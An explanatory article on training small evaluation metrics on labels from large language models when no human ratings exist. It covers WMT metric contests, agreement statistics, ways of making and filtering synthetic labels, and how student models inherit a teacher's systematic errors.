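# Training Evaluation Metrics on Labels from Language Models When No Human Labels Exist

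## Why metrics are trained on labels from language models

An evaluation metric for generated text scores the quality of a text such as a translation, a summary or a chatbot's answer. Some metrics are fixed formulas, while others are learned, meaning that developers train a model to predict the scores that people gave to a set of examples. When nobody has rated any examples, developers can have a large language model (LLM) label them and train a smaller model on those labels. This method is most attractive when there are no human ratings, but it is also hardest to check then, because developers have no human scores to compare with the metric's.

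In 2026, the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, 2026) added Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi to the target languages in its contest for metrics. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes preparing an entry to score translations from English into Northern Sámi. Garland and Berger had no human ratings to develop on, and neither of them speaks the language, so they built a substitute dataset from 2,000 longer segments of text. They left 1,000 unchanged and damaged the rest with random punctuation errors, missing or extra words and stray pieces of English. A usable scoring method should at least tell the two halves apart, but Garland and Berger call the dataset "nowhere near equivalent to a real development dataset". Modern translation systems tend to fail by producing fluent sentences that mean the wrong thing, and random damage doesn't resemble those errors.

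The shortage also affects widely spoken languages. In July 2026, WMT dropped English–Korean from the contest because the organisers could not obtain human evaluations for it.

### Fixed metrics, learned metrics and judges

The best-known fixed metric is BLEU. It counts how many of a translation's word sequences also occur in a reference, which is a professional translation of the same sentence, and it penalises output that is too short. chrF does the same with sequences of characters. Neither needs training, so both work in any language for which someone can supply a reference. However, both handle paraphrases poorly. Mohtashami, Verzetti and Rubenstein (2023) point out in *Learning Translation Quality Evaluation on Low Resource Languages from Large Language Models* that a formula that counts shared words gives no credit to "there are no clouds above" when the reference is "the sky is clear",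 though the two mean nearly the same thing.

Learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET address this. BLEURT compares the translation with the reference, and COMET also uses the source sentence. Their developers start with a pre-trained language model, which already represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, and fine-tune it on translations scored by skilled bilingual annotators. In the scheme that WMT used for most languages in 2025, an annotator marks the errors in a translation and then sets a slider between 0 ("broken") and 100 ("perfect"). Annotation is slow and expensive, so the public collections of scored translations are small or cover mainly popular languages, and a metric trained on them may do worse elsewhere.

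A judge is a generative language model that evaluates text by writing a score or a verdict. In the simplest version, a developer puts the source, the translation and some instructions into a prompt and reads the score, so nobody has to collect ratings for training. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Beyond Prompts* that their best judges cost about a twentieth as much as expert annotation. However, a judge can only be as good as the underlying model's command of the language, which is a problem for a language like Ligurian. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) lists this dependence among the limitations of its own rankings.

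### Why train a student when the judge already works

If a judge can score translations, a team could call it for every evaluation, or call it once on a large batch of examples and train a smaller model to reproduce its scores. *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the two models in the general version of this second arrangement the annotator and the task learner. More commonly, the model that supplies the labels is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is called the student. The generator is the separate model that wrote the text under evaluation. Transfer is how well a metric trained on LLM labels predicts human judgments, including on texts unlike those it trained on.

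Cost is the usual reason for training a student metric instead of scoring with the large model directly. Garland and Berger designed their judge to be as cheap as possible. It returns a score without an explanation, and one call handles up to 20 segments. Scoring the WMT26 test data still took 68.2 million tokens (word fragments) of input and 10.7 million of output. A team that rescores its system after every change pays for a run like this each time. Mohtashami and colleagues note that with a student, developers pay to query the large model only once, when they create the training data.

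Training a small student model on a large teacher model's labels saves money only if the student then scores enough text. Suppose a team buys 100,000 labels from the teacher. If the team only needs to score 5,000 translations, the teacher could have scored them directly with a twentieth of the calls. If it needs to filter 50 million sentence pairs, training the student takes 100,000 teacher calls instead of 50 million. The student is also much faster, because it is smaller and outputs a single number instead of writing text.

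Reproducibility is another reason to train a metric, however many texts need scoring. Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, object that commercial models have opaque versions and that providers withdraw them, so a score from last year may be impossible to reproduce. Even an unchanged judge can vary from run to run. The Tencent Hunyuan Team, in *Hy-MT3* (2026), scored 651 translations ten times each with an automatic evaluator that averages two judges. The scores for one translation had an average standard deviation of 3.31 points on a 100-point scale. Ten professional annotators differed from each other by 15.57 points, though the comparison slightly favors the evaluator because it sets ten reruns of one system against ten different people. A trained metric with frozen weights can return the same score every time, whether or not that score is correct. It can also run on a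 team's own hardware, which matters when the texts are medical or legal records.

None of these advantages requires LLM labels. Wang and Lee trained their 1.7-billion-parameter model, which fits on one consumer graphics card, on human scores for 679 answers to questions about the Singapore Prison Service. Its agreement with the annotators was 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.25 for the best prompted commercial model. The true gap is probably smaller, because they added paraphrased copies before splitting the data into training and test sets, so versions of one example could land in both. Still, a team that can get several hundred good human ratings should probably consider training on them before using LLM labels.

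### Measures of agreement with people

Claims about transfer rely on a few statistics, and the same metric can score well on one and only moderately on another. For example, people might score four translations 20, 40, 60 and 80, while a metric gives them 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and here it is 0.83. It depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. If the metric had given 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, with every translation in the right order, Pearson would still be only 0.90, because the jump from 0.3 to 0.9 is much larger than the other steps. One extreme score can therefore change the correlation a lot.

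Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and then does the same calculation. People's ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the metric's are 2, 1, 3, 4, which gives a correlation of 0.80. If the metric's order matched people's, the correlation would be 1, however far apart the scores were.

Kendall correlation compares how the metric and people order each pair of translations. Four translations make six pairs. The metric orders five of them as people did and one the opposite way, so the correlation is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Some papers instead report pairwise accuracy, which is 5 / 6 = 0.83. The same set of scores gives 0.83, 0.80, 0.67 or 0.83 depending on the measure, so comparing a Kendall figure from one paper with a Pearson figure from another is weak evidence of which metric is better.

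People often give only yes-or-no labels, such as "error-free" or "faulty". ROC-AUC is then the probability that the metric scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose the metric gives two error-free translations 0.9 and 0.6, and three faulty ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The error-free translation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so ROC-AUC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. ROC-AUC does not depend on a cut-off between good and bad, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but using the metric as a yes/no classifier still requires choosing one. Garland and Berger show two systems with nearly the same ROC-AUC whose usefulness as classifiers changes quite differently as the cut-off moves.

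Raw agreement between two sets of labels is nearly worthless when bad texts are rare, because labellers who accept almost everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Suppose a person and a metric each accept 90 of 100 translations and give the same verdict on 84. Two labellers who each accepted 90% at random would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each had accepted only half, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68.

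### Scoring one text and ranking generators

All these statistics can apply to single texts or to whole generators, and the results can differ between the two. In this example, two generators, A and B, translate the same three sentences.

| Sentence | People: A | People: B | Metric: A | Metric: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
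| Mean | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 |

The metric scores the wrong translation higher for two sentences out of three, so its item-level agreement with people is poor. Its system-level agreement is perfect because its averages match theirs exactly. Errors on single texts cancel out when they are random, but not when the metric is biased toward one generator's style. Choosing the better generator requires system-level agreement, while catching a bad translation before it reaches a reader requires item-level agreement.

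The split was strong in the 2025 contest. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. The 2026 figures come from *Hy-MT3*, which reproduces them from the organisers' findings.

| Contest | Metric | Item level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 (judge) | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| 2025 | COMET-22 (learned) | 0.539 | 0.709 |
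| 2025 | chrF (fixed) | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash (judge) | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| 2026 | COMET-22 (learned) | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| 2026 | chrF (fixed) | 0.601 | 0.890 |

The item-level columns report pairwise accuracy in 2025 and a form of Pearson correlation in 2026, so only comparisons within a year mean much. In 2025 GPT-4.1 shared first place at ranking generators but came eighteenth at scoring single segments, behind a formula that counts characters. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the old formulas surprising. They suspect it is due to the test material, which was deliberately difficult and came in long paragraphs, but they did not establish the cause.

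By 2026 the best judges led at both levels, but a judge built on the older Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.510 at item level that year, well below chrF. The choice of teacher therefore matters, especially at item level, because a student learns from scores for single texts.

### Four meanings of "no human labels"

When developers say they trained a metric without human labels, they may mean that no person rated the student's training texts. They could also mean that the teacher was trained without human ratings, that nobody used ratings to choose the teacher's prompt, or that no ratings exist to test the result. Most published work meets only the first condition. A good result in such work shows that a team can do without human ratings of the student's training texts, usually with help from human judgment at the other three stages.

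Even the first condition can hold only in part. Mohtashami and colleagues used Google's PaLM as the teacher for lower-resource languages, and no person rated their new sentence pairs. But they mixed those pairs into the existing human-rated data for BLEURT, so their student also learned from many human judgments in the languages that WMT had covered.

The teacher's own training is harder to inspect. Developers usually tune chat models on people's preferences between answers, and the ratings from past WMT contests are in a public repository, where anyone collecting training data could download them. Wang and Lee split a published set of rating criteria into six finer ones, partly to reduce the chance that the commercial models had already seen them, and outsiders can rarely do more than take precautions like this.

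Metrics trained on labels from a language model can still depend on human labels, because researchers sometimes use human labels to choose the prompt. Popov and colleagues tried eight prompts for marking translation errors on the same model, GPT-5.2, and compared the marked errors with those marked by professional linguists. The F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, ranged from 27.0 to 39.3. Adding worked examples from ordinary WMT annotations to the best prompt lowered its score to 37.0 on average, whereas adding examples that several experts had agreed on raised it. They needed expert annotations to know which prompt to keep. Mohtashami and colleagues likewise chose their scoring prompt by its correlation with human scores, and Garland and Berger chose theirs using human-annotated Chinese and German translations.

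A prompt chosen in one language may work in another. Several of the design choices that Popov and colleagues made for English–Russian also held up on five other language pairs, which gives this idea some support. But those pairs involve only English, German, Chinese, Czech and Italian, so they provide little evidence about Northern Sámi.

Testing still requires examples that people have rated and that developers have kept out of training. Mohtashami and colleagues had between 1,000 and 2,000 such examples per language, each scored by a single rater, which is limited but far better than nothing. Garland and Berger had only their damaged sentences, so they could not tell whether a newer model would score Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi better than the cheaper one they used everywhere else. They entered both versions and waited for the human ratings.

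## How the training texts and labels are made

A developer who has no human ratings needs texts to score and scores for them. The usual steps are to choose source texts, obtain outputs based on them, have a teacher label the outputs, drop labels that look unreliable, and set some examples aside for testing. Suppose a developer wants a metric that checks whether summaries agree with the news articles they summarise. One short article reads: "The town council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs from May to August. Buses will run along Station Road instead." The developer has three summaries of it:

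- A: The council voted to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs from May to August.
- B: The council voted unanimously to close the Mill Street bridge for the summer.
- C: The council voted to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs from May to October.

Much of the recent research on these steps involved training text classifiers or search models, not metrics. It suggests which techniques produce useful training data, but it does not show how well a metric trained the same way would agree with people.

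### Choosing source texts

The source texts should resemble the ones the metric will later score, here local news. They need no labels, so an archive is enough, but archives are repetitive. If forty articles cover the same bridge, the student trains on forty versions of one example. In *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) built training data for search models with a system called SYNTRA. They went through each collection in random order, skipping documents that closely resembled one they had already picked. They selected 10,000 documents from each collection that was large enough.

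If there is no archive, or privacy rules keep it closed, an LLM can write the source texts too. Such texts tend to be too alike. In *RadAnnotate* (2026), synthetic radiology reports had a similarity of 0.914 to one another, compared with 0.850 for real reports. Models trained only on the synthetic reports performed almost as well as those trained on real ones for clear-cut categories and slightly worse for more variable ones. Synthetic texts can also be too easy. *SHELF* (2026) cites an experiment in which Gill and colleagues used a model to write new versions of two reading-comprehension datasets. The new versions met the annotation guidelines but were easier for models than the human-written originals. A metric trained on invented news might therefore work less well on real articles, which contain corrections, quotations and conflicting figures.

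### Real outputs and damaged texts

Summaries A and B come from real generators. C is a copy of A in which the developer changed "August" to "October".

Real outputs contain the mistakes that generators actually make, but nobody knows which outputs are faulty until the teacher labels them, so the teacher's mistakes go into the training data. Good generators also make few errors. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines several human-annotated datasets of machine-written text. In one set of summaries from modern models, annotators marked only 3% of the words as unsupported, compared with 47% in a set from older systems. A developer can get more faulty examples by adding weak generators, but Huang and Lane warn that the older systems' errors differ significantly from those of modern models.

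C needs no teacher, because the developer already knows what is wrong with it. More elaborate methods produce subtler damage. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes one from 2021, in which Zhou and colleagues corrupted good sentences and had a language model reconstruct them, producing fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. The label can still be wrong, because some damage is harmless. If the developer had deleted "for repairs" from A, the summary would still be faithful but would be labelled "faulty". This is a bigger problem where quality is a matter of taste. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), manual checks showed that deliberate corruption worked less well on creative writing than on maths and code, and the main analysis excluded creative writing.

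More seriously, a student may learn to recognise synthetic errors instead of natural ones. If every faulty example has one changed date or number, the student may check dates and numbers and ignore words like "unanimously". In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) describe a middle option between natural and synthetic errors, which is to arrange conditions that make a generator fail. For example, the developer could have a model summarise the bridge article from its headline alone. The model would make its own errors, but a teacher would have to find them.

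*HalluPeer* (2026) tested whether damage of this kind can prepare a detector for real errors. Its developers had a model insert false statements into peer reviews of scientific papers and trained detectors on the result. They then annotated 1,161 real reviews from a different conference by hand and found 20 genuine errors. A detector built on Qwen3-32B caught all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the clean cases. If each error was in a separate review, that makes about 250 false alarms, so only about one flag in fourteen was correct. Replacing the model that inserted the errors in the test set barely changed the scores, which suggests that the detectors had not just learned one model's style. But all the inserting models followed the same procedure, so this test would not have revealed whether the detectors relied on artefacts of that procedure.

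In factual checking, TrueTeacher, a 2023 method, got better results from labelled real summaries than from damaged ones.

The share of faulty examples in the training data also affects how often a detector flags errors. Huang and Lane tested PsiloQA, a detector trained on examples of which 96% contained errors. It scored an F1 of 0.556 on a set of answers with many errors but 0.072 on a set with few, because it flagged far too much. A detector trained on RAGTruth, where errors are rare, tended to flag too little on other data. People labeled RAGTruth, so the problem is not limited to labels from language models. Training on one copy like C for every good summary would teach the student that half of all summaries are wrong.

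### Judging a text or writing one to fit a label

The most direct way to get a label is to show the teacher the article and a finished summary and ask whether the article supports the summary. The teacher may overlook "unanimously" in B. Such mistakes are rarely spread evenly across classes. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) examined Llama 3 70B's labels for a dataset of semantic relationships. About half were wrong, and the errors depended on how the classes were related, unlike artificially added noise. A teacher that grades summaries would probably confuse "minor error" with "major error" more often than with "no error".

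Unclear instructions cause other mistakes. Asking whether the article "supports" B leaves open whether "for the summer" is close enough to "from May to August". Lyu and colleagues describe a case from financial search, where a user asked whether paying extra on a mortgage would let them postpone later payments. One document explained why it would not, but the labelling model marked the document as irrelevant because it did not help with the plan. Their system checked its labels against a few pairs known to be relevant, typically five per task, and had a model rewrite the instructions when it found a mismatch. On two of six tasks, search models trained on data made with the original instructions did worse than a general-purpose baseline, but those trained on data made with the revised instructions did better than the baseline. The revisions covered both the labels and the search queries, so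 the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

Lyu and colleagues also compared the labels with human judgments. Seven people rated the relevance of 150 pairs of queries and documents on a scale from 0 to 3. Scores of 2 and 3 counted as relevant, 1 as plausible but wrong, and 0 as unrelated. When the only distinction was between relevant and not relevant, the model agreed with the majority on 137 pairs (91.3%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.719. With all three classes, agreement dropped to 68.7% and kappa to 0.510, mostly because of disagreements about whether a wrong document was plausible or unrelated. The raters also agreed less with each other when using three classes. Their kappa, calculated with a version for more than two raters, fell from 0.606 to 0.483. Three of the raters co-wrote the study and the other four were students in the same research group, so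 outside raters might agree less with the model.

Alternatively, the developer can start from the label, asking a model for "a summary with exactly one factual error" and storing the result with that label without having a teacher judge it. This supplies as many examples of each class as the developer wants. But the model may write a correct summary, or it may write B, which arguably has two errors. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein (2026) found that texts written this way often failed to match their labels. Aperstein had an LLM score how well each text supported its label and used the scores to filter the data. The scores agreed moderately with human labels (kappa 0.56). A classifier trained only on the synthetic texts reached about 52% of the performance of one trained on real data. Training on the synthetic texts first and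 then on real ones worked as well as training on real data alone, or slightly better.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CASTLE*, used a different version of this approach for Airbnb's search engine. They took two listings from the same search results, one of which the guest had booked or looked at more closely, and had a model write a query that fitted that listing better than the other. They had therefore decided which listing to label as more relevant before the query existed. A developer could do the same with summaries by taking a short one and a detailed one and having a model write an instruction that the short one follows better.

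Labels made this way are guaranteed to be correct only if the model writes a query that fits, although Wei and colleagues argue that they are correct by design. Three annotators checked 200 examples and agreed with 91%, 93% and 92% of the labels on average; most of the rest were split between disagreement and queries too vague to decide. GPT models' judgments matched about 99% of the labels on pairs that a GPT model had made. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to models recognising their own patterns, so a developer who only checked the labels with another GPT model would have overestimated their quality. Only 3.9% of the generated queries had one or two words, compared with 34.9% of real queries, and searches for a mood such as "dreamy and cozy" were hard to imitate.

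### Scores, error lists and preferences

The simplest label is a single number. The developer asks the teacher to score each summary from 0 to 4 and trains the student to predict that score. But with only five possible scores, many summaries tie. Asking for decimals allows finer distinctions but makes the teacher's confidence harder to read from its token probabilities. As *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) explains, a model writes "3.8" as three tokens, so the probability of the first token, "3", covers 3.8 as well as 3.

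A probability-weighted score keeps the whole-number scale but uses all the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the possible scores:

score = [0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4)] / [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4)]

The division is necessary because the teacher may give some probability to other tokens, such as a word that introduces the score. Suppose the teacher assigns these probabilities to the three summaries:

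| Summary | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | Likeliest score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 4 | 3.68 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2 | 1.95 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2 | 1.55 |

For B, the top of the formula is 0.25 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 1.85, and dividing by 0.95 gives 1.95. B and C would both get a 2 as single numbers, but C's weighted score is lower. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues that reducing the probabilities to one score discards information and leads to inconsistent comparisons. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which scored companies' climate disclosures, weighted scores were better overall than raw scores at separating top-rated companies from the others. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) used weighted scores to train a small model for recommendations, and checked that the score tokens had a combined probability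 above 0.9. If the total is much lower, the teacher may not have followed the format. The method requires access to token probabilities. If a provider doesn't offer them, a developer can ask for several scores and average them, but this costs more.

With an error list, the teacher names each error and its severity, and a fixed rule converts the list to a score. A common convention from translation weights a major error 5 and a minor error 1. In B, the teacher might mark "unanimously" as major, since three members voted against, and "for the summer" as minor. In C, it would mark "October" as major.

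| Summary | Major errors | Minor errors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 5 |

B is now worse than C, although C had the lower weighted score. A student would learn a different ranking from each format, and neither is obviously right. Error lists are easier to check, because a developer can see what the teacher marked as wrong. But the score depends heavily on which errors the teacher finds and how severe it rates them. If the teacher labeled "for the summer" a major error, B's penalty would rise from 6 to 10, and if it missed "unanimously", the penalty would fall to 1. Longer texts also accumulate more penalties, so developers may need to divide the total by the text's length.

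Some developers train the student to mark the faulty words, which adds disagreement about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov compared pairs of human annotators who had marked different words in chatbot answers. In 22.3% of these pairs, the annotators had marked the same number of passages, and one annotator's markings lay inside the other's. Converting the list of errors to a penalty avoids this problem as long as the number of errors stays the same.

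A preference pair records only that one text, A, is better than another, B. The student still gives each text its own score. A common training method turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that A is better, 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))), and adjusts the student to raise that probability. If the student gives A a 2 and B a 1, the probability is 0.73. Preferences can be labeled without defining what a score of 2 means, but they do not show whether B is nearly as good as A or useless.

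The teacher can choose the better text in a pair, or the developer can construct the pair so that the better text is known in advance. Tan and colleagues list several assumptions researchers have used to do this, such as that a larger model given more worked examples writes better answers than a smaller one, or that a fine-tuned model beats its untuned version. These assumptions may hold on average but fail for a particular pair, since a small model could have written the better text. Self-Taught Evaluators, a 2024 method for training chatbot judges, gets its worse answers by having a model answer a slightly different question.

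### Several candidate labels or several teachers

Forcing a teacher to choose one label when it is unsure can produce a wrong one. CanDist, the method in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), lets the teacher give several possible labels and leaves the choice to the student. For summary B, the teacher might answer "minor error or major error" and rule out "no error". Training starts with a weight of 0.5 on each candidate. Suppose the student, after one round, gives "major error" a probability of 0.6, "minor error" 0.2 and "no error" 0.2. The method ignores the label that the teacher ruled out and rescales the other two, so the new target is 0.75 for "major error" and 0.25 for "minor error". The method relies on neural networks tending to learn common patterns before they memorise odd examples. If the student's most probable label is not among the candidates,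 the method sets the example aside, unless the student's prediction later becomes very confident.

Xia and colleagues tested this on six text classification tasks, with GPT-3.5 as the teacher and, on most tasks, a small RoBERTa model as the student. On a task that sorts questions by topic, the teacher's single label was right 71% of the time, while its list of labels it considered possible, which averaged 1.7 labels, contained the right one 89% of the time. The student trained on these lists reached 87.8% accuracy on new questions, compared with 81.0% for ordinary training on single labels. Having the teacher pick from its own candidates worked much less well, so most of the gain came from the student learning across many examples. Human labels were still far better on some tasks. With them, the same student reached 97.8% on question topics and 93.3% on banking requests, where it reached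 only about 76% without them. On two other tasks the difference was under half a percentage point. Xia and colleagues designed the method for classes, and it would need changes to work with continuous scores.

A developer can also ask several teachers and take a majority vote. Suppose three teachers judge whether each summary is faithful. All three accept A, two reject B, and only one notices the wrong month in C, so the majority is right about A and B but wrong about C. Voting helps most when the teachers make different mistakes. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a project that used majority votes from three LLMs to make 48,330 labels for media bias. Classifiers trained on these labels matched classifiers trained on human labels and beat the individual teachers on several measures.

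*IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how one inaccurate model can make a panel's majority vote less accurate. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether passages from company accounts complied with particular accounting rules, did not comply, or were unrelated to them. The panel cost at least $3 per 1,000 pairs of rule and passage. Human analysts then labelled the pairs on which the models disagreed. GPT-4.1 had answered "not complied" on 95.5% of these pairs, and the majority vote scored a weighted F1 of 0.671, below the 0.713 that Gemini scored alone. These were the hardest pairs, so the scores are weak evidence of how accurate the vote was overall.

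### Filtering the labels

The developer can next drop labels that are likely to be wrong, for example by keeping only those on which all the teachers agree. In the example that would leave only A, so the student would have no faulty summaries to train on. Akasukpe and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their three models disagreed on 44% of all pairs, but on 63% of those whose final label was "complied", the rarest class. No person checked the unanimous labels, so some may also be wrong.

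Even so, unanimous labels were useful for training. Akasukpe and colleagues trained each of two versions of a search model to find the passages relevant to a given accounting rule, once with 4,930 unanimous panel labels and once with 1,616 human labels.

| Model version | Labels | Rules seen in training, top 5 | New rules, top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSDAE | Human | 6.2% | 36.0% |
| TSDAE | Panel | 4.7% | 40.0% |
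| SimCSE | Human | 7.8% | 32.0% |
| SimCSE | Panel | 5.7% | 48.0% |

The percentages measure how well the model placed relevant passages among its first 5 or 15 results. Human labels gave better results on familiar rules and panel labels on new ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped throughout. There were only 25 new rules, so even the gap between 32% and 48% is only about four rules. The panel also supplied three times as many labels, and the human labels came from pairs on which the models had disagreed. The comparison supports using many cheap labels when human ones are scarce, but it does not show that a panel label is as good as a human one.

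The developer can also drop low-confidence labels from a single teacher. In the example, the developer might keep A and discard B and C, whose probabilities are spread over several scores. But low-confidence labels often belong to difficult texts, so the student then trains on few of those texts. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) tested this kind of filter on four classification datasets and also tried combining several annotations of the same text. The two techniques recovered only 60–75% of the performance lost by using LLM labels instead of human ones.

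### Splitting the data

Finally, the developer divides the examples into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set. All three summaries of the bridge article should go into the same set. If A were in the training set and C in the test set, the student could do well by remembering the article. Akasukpe and colleagues did not group their data this way when they tested a separate classifier that combined the three models' answers. They note that its results apply to new pairs of rules and passages, but not to new company filings. The few examples used to write the teacher's instructions should also stay out of the test set. Lyu and colleagues took theirs from public benchmarks, and for some tasks from the part meant for evaluation.

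A test set labeled by an LLM mainly measures whether the trained model has learned to imitate that LLM. When Wei and colleagues trained a model to reorder Airbnb's search results, its accuracy rose from 62.0% to 88.4%, but the test examples came from the same synthetic process as the training data. The gain might be smaller on real queries.

*Auto-Features* (2026) separates human and LLM labels more carefully. Its model identifies car features in adverts, and about 65% of the labels in its main test sets came from an LLM. For a stricter test, the researchers trained a student model only on LLM labels from 814 adverts and tested it on 210 adverts labelled entirely by people. The student's F1 was 55.2%, while the LLM's own labels scored 70.2% on the same adverts. The LLM had an easier task, because people had already marked where the features were mentioned and it only had to identify them.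 The student therefore probably lost less in training than the 15-point gap suggests.

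## What a student can learn from imperfect labels

A student trains on the teacher's labels instead of human judgments, so training only makes it better at predicting those labels. How well it predicts human judgments depends on the teacher's mistakes. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many examples, but the student learns to repeat systematic ones.

### Training objectives

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the student's output moves away from the label. For scores, the usual loss is squared error:

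loss = (student's score − teacher's score)²

If the teacher gave summary B of the bridge article a score of 2, a student that predicts 3 has a loss of 1, and a student that predicts 4 has a loss of 4.

For classes such as "minor error" and "major error", the usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −log(probability that the student gives to the teacher's class)

Suppose the teacher's label is "major error". A student that gives this class a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51 (with natural logarithms), and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. When a label divides its weight among several classes, as in the method of Xia and colleagues, the loss is a weighted average of the losses for those classes.

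For preference pairs, the usual loss is the logistic loss. It applies the same negative logarithm to the probability that the student derives from the two scores:

loss = −log(probability that the text the teacher preferred is better)

When A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability that A is better is 0.73, so the loss is 0.31 if the teacher labeled A as better and 1.31 if it labeled B as better.

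With enough data, a student trained with squared error approaches the teacher's average score for texts it cannot tell apart. Suppose the teacher scores four summaries 1, 3, 4 and 4, and the student cannot tell them apart, so it must give all four the same score s. The total loss, (1 − s)² + (3 − s)² + (4 − s)² + (4 − s)², is smallest when s is the mean, 3, where it equals 6. Predicting the most common score, 4, would give a loss of 10.

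A student trained with cross-entropy learns how often the teacher assigns each class. If the teacher calls 70% of summaries of a certain kind faulty, the best prediction for that kind is 0.7. When the student learns from pairwise preferences with the logistic loss, the gap between two scores approaches the logarithm of the odds that the teacher prefers one to the other. A teacher that prefers one kind of summary 73% of the time therefore produces a gap of about 1. If the teacher prefers it every time, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart and the size of the gap partly reflects how long training ran.

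### Random and systematic errors

It helps to divide the teacher's score into three parts:

teacher's score = human score + systematic error + random error

Suppose a teacher using the 0-to-4 scale adds half a point to every long summary, and its scores also vary at random with a standard deviation of 1 point. The random errors typically shift the average score of 25 long summaries by 0.2 points, and the average of 10,000 by 0.01. The extra half point remains in both averages, so collecting more labels brings the student's scores for long summaries closer to a value that is half a point too high.

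An error can be random in this sense even if it is the same on every run. A teacher might give one summary the same wrong score every time, but if its errors on similar summaries go in other directions, the student can average them out. The student can't do this if it memorises individual labels, which is easier with a small training set. Asking the teacher ten times about each summary removes the variation between runs but leaves the half-point error.

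Reidsma and Carletta simulated both kinds of error in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008). They generated 3,000 examples with known correct labels in five classes and corrupted the labels to imitate a careless human coder. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted examples and measured its accuracy on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels.

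When the errors were random, the network scored higher on the correct labels than on the corrupted ones. It had not learned the noise, so its correct predictions were counted as errors wherever the test label was wrong. When the simulated coder overused one label, the result reversed at lower levels of agreement between coders. The network learned to overuse the same label, and its accuracy on the corrupted test set was too high. If the relationship between the features and the labels was weak, this could happen even at a kappa above 0.8, which many researchers treated as a guarantee of good data. Changing the size of the dataset made little difference. A test set labelled by the teacher can therefore either underestimate or overestimate the accuracy of a student metric.

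Reidsma and Carletta also suggest taking only the examples on which two labellers disagree and checking whether one's labels predict the other's. If they do, the disagreements have a pattern that a student could learn. The check would miss errors that two teachers share, such as overrating long summaries, because the teachers wouldn't disagree about them.

*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a student model that reproduced its teacher's errors but not its random variation. Badanin needed descriptions of playing style for 30 million sides of chess games to train a chess model that follows requests such as "solid, safe, risk-free chess". The teacher, Gemma-4-31B, wrote five descriptions for each of about 3 million sides, using the moves and a card of measured features, such as captures and castling. Badanin then trained a 1-billion-parameter student on these descriptions to label the rest. The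 student isn't a metric, because it writes text rather than scoring it, but it learned from LLM labels in the same way a metric would.

Badanin compared the claims in the student's descriptions with those in the teacher's. The student agreed with the teacher slightly more than two samples from the teacher agreed with each other (106% of the teacher's self-agreement), likely because the student always wrote its most probable description, whereas the teacher's samples varied. But the student also contradicted the feature card in 4.5% of its descriptions, close to the teacher's 4.7%. Typical contradictions were claims of a sacrifice that never happened or of a queen trade in a game where the queens stayed on the board. After Badanin retrained the student on only the 80% of description sets with no contradictions, its contradiction rate fell to 0.5%.

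Adding labels from a worse teacher produced worse students. The second teacher Badanin used, Apertus-v1.5-70B, contradicted the card in 18.2% of its descriptions of the audited games, usually by inventing a sacrifice. Students trained on a mixture of both teachers' labels contradicted the card in 14–19% of their descriptions. The second teacher's descriptions had seemed as good as the first's to a person reading them.

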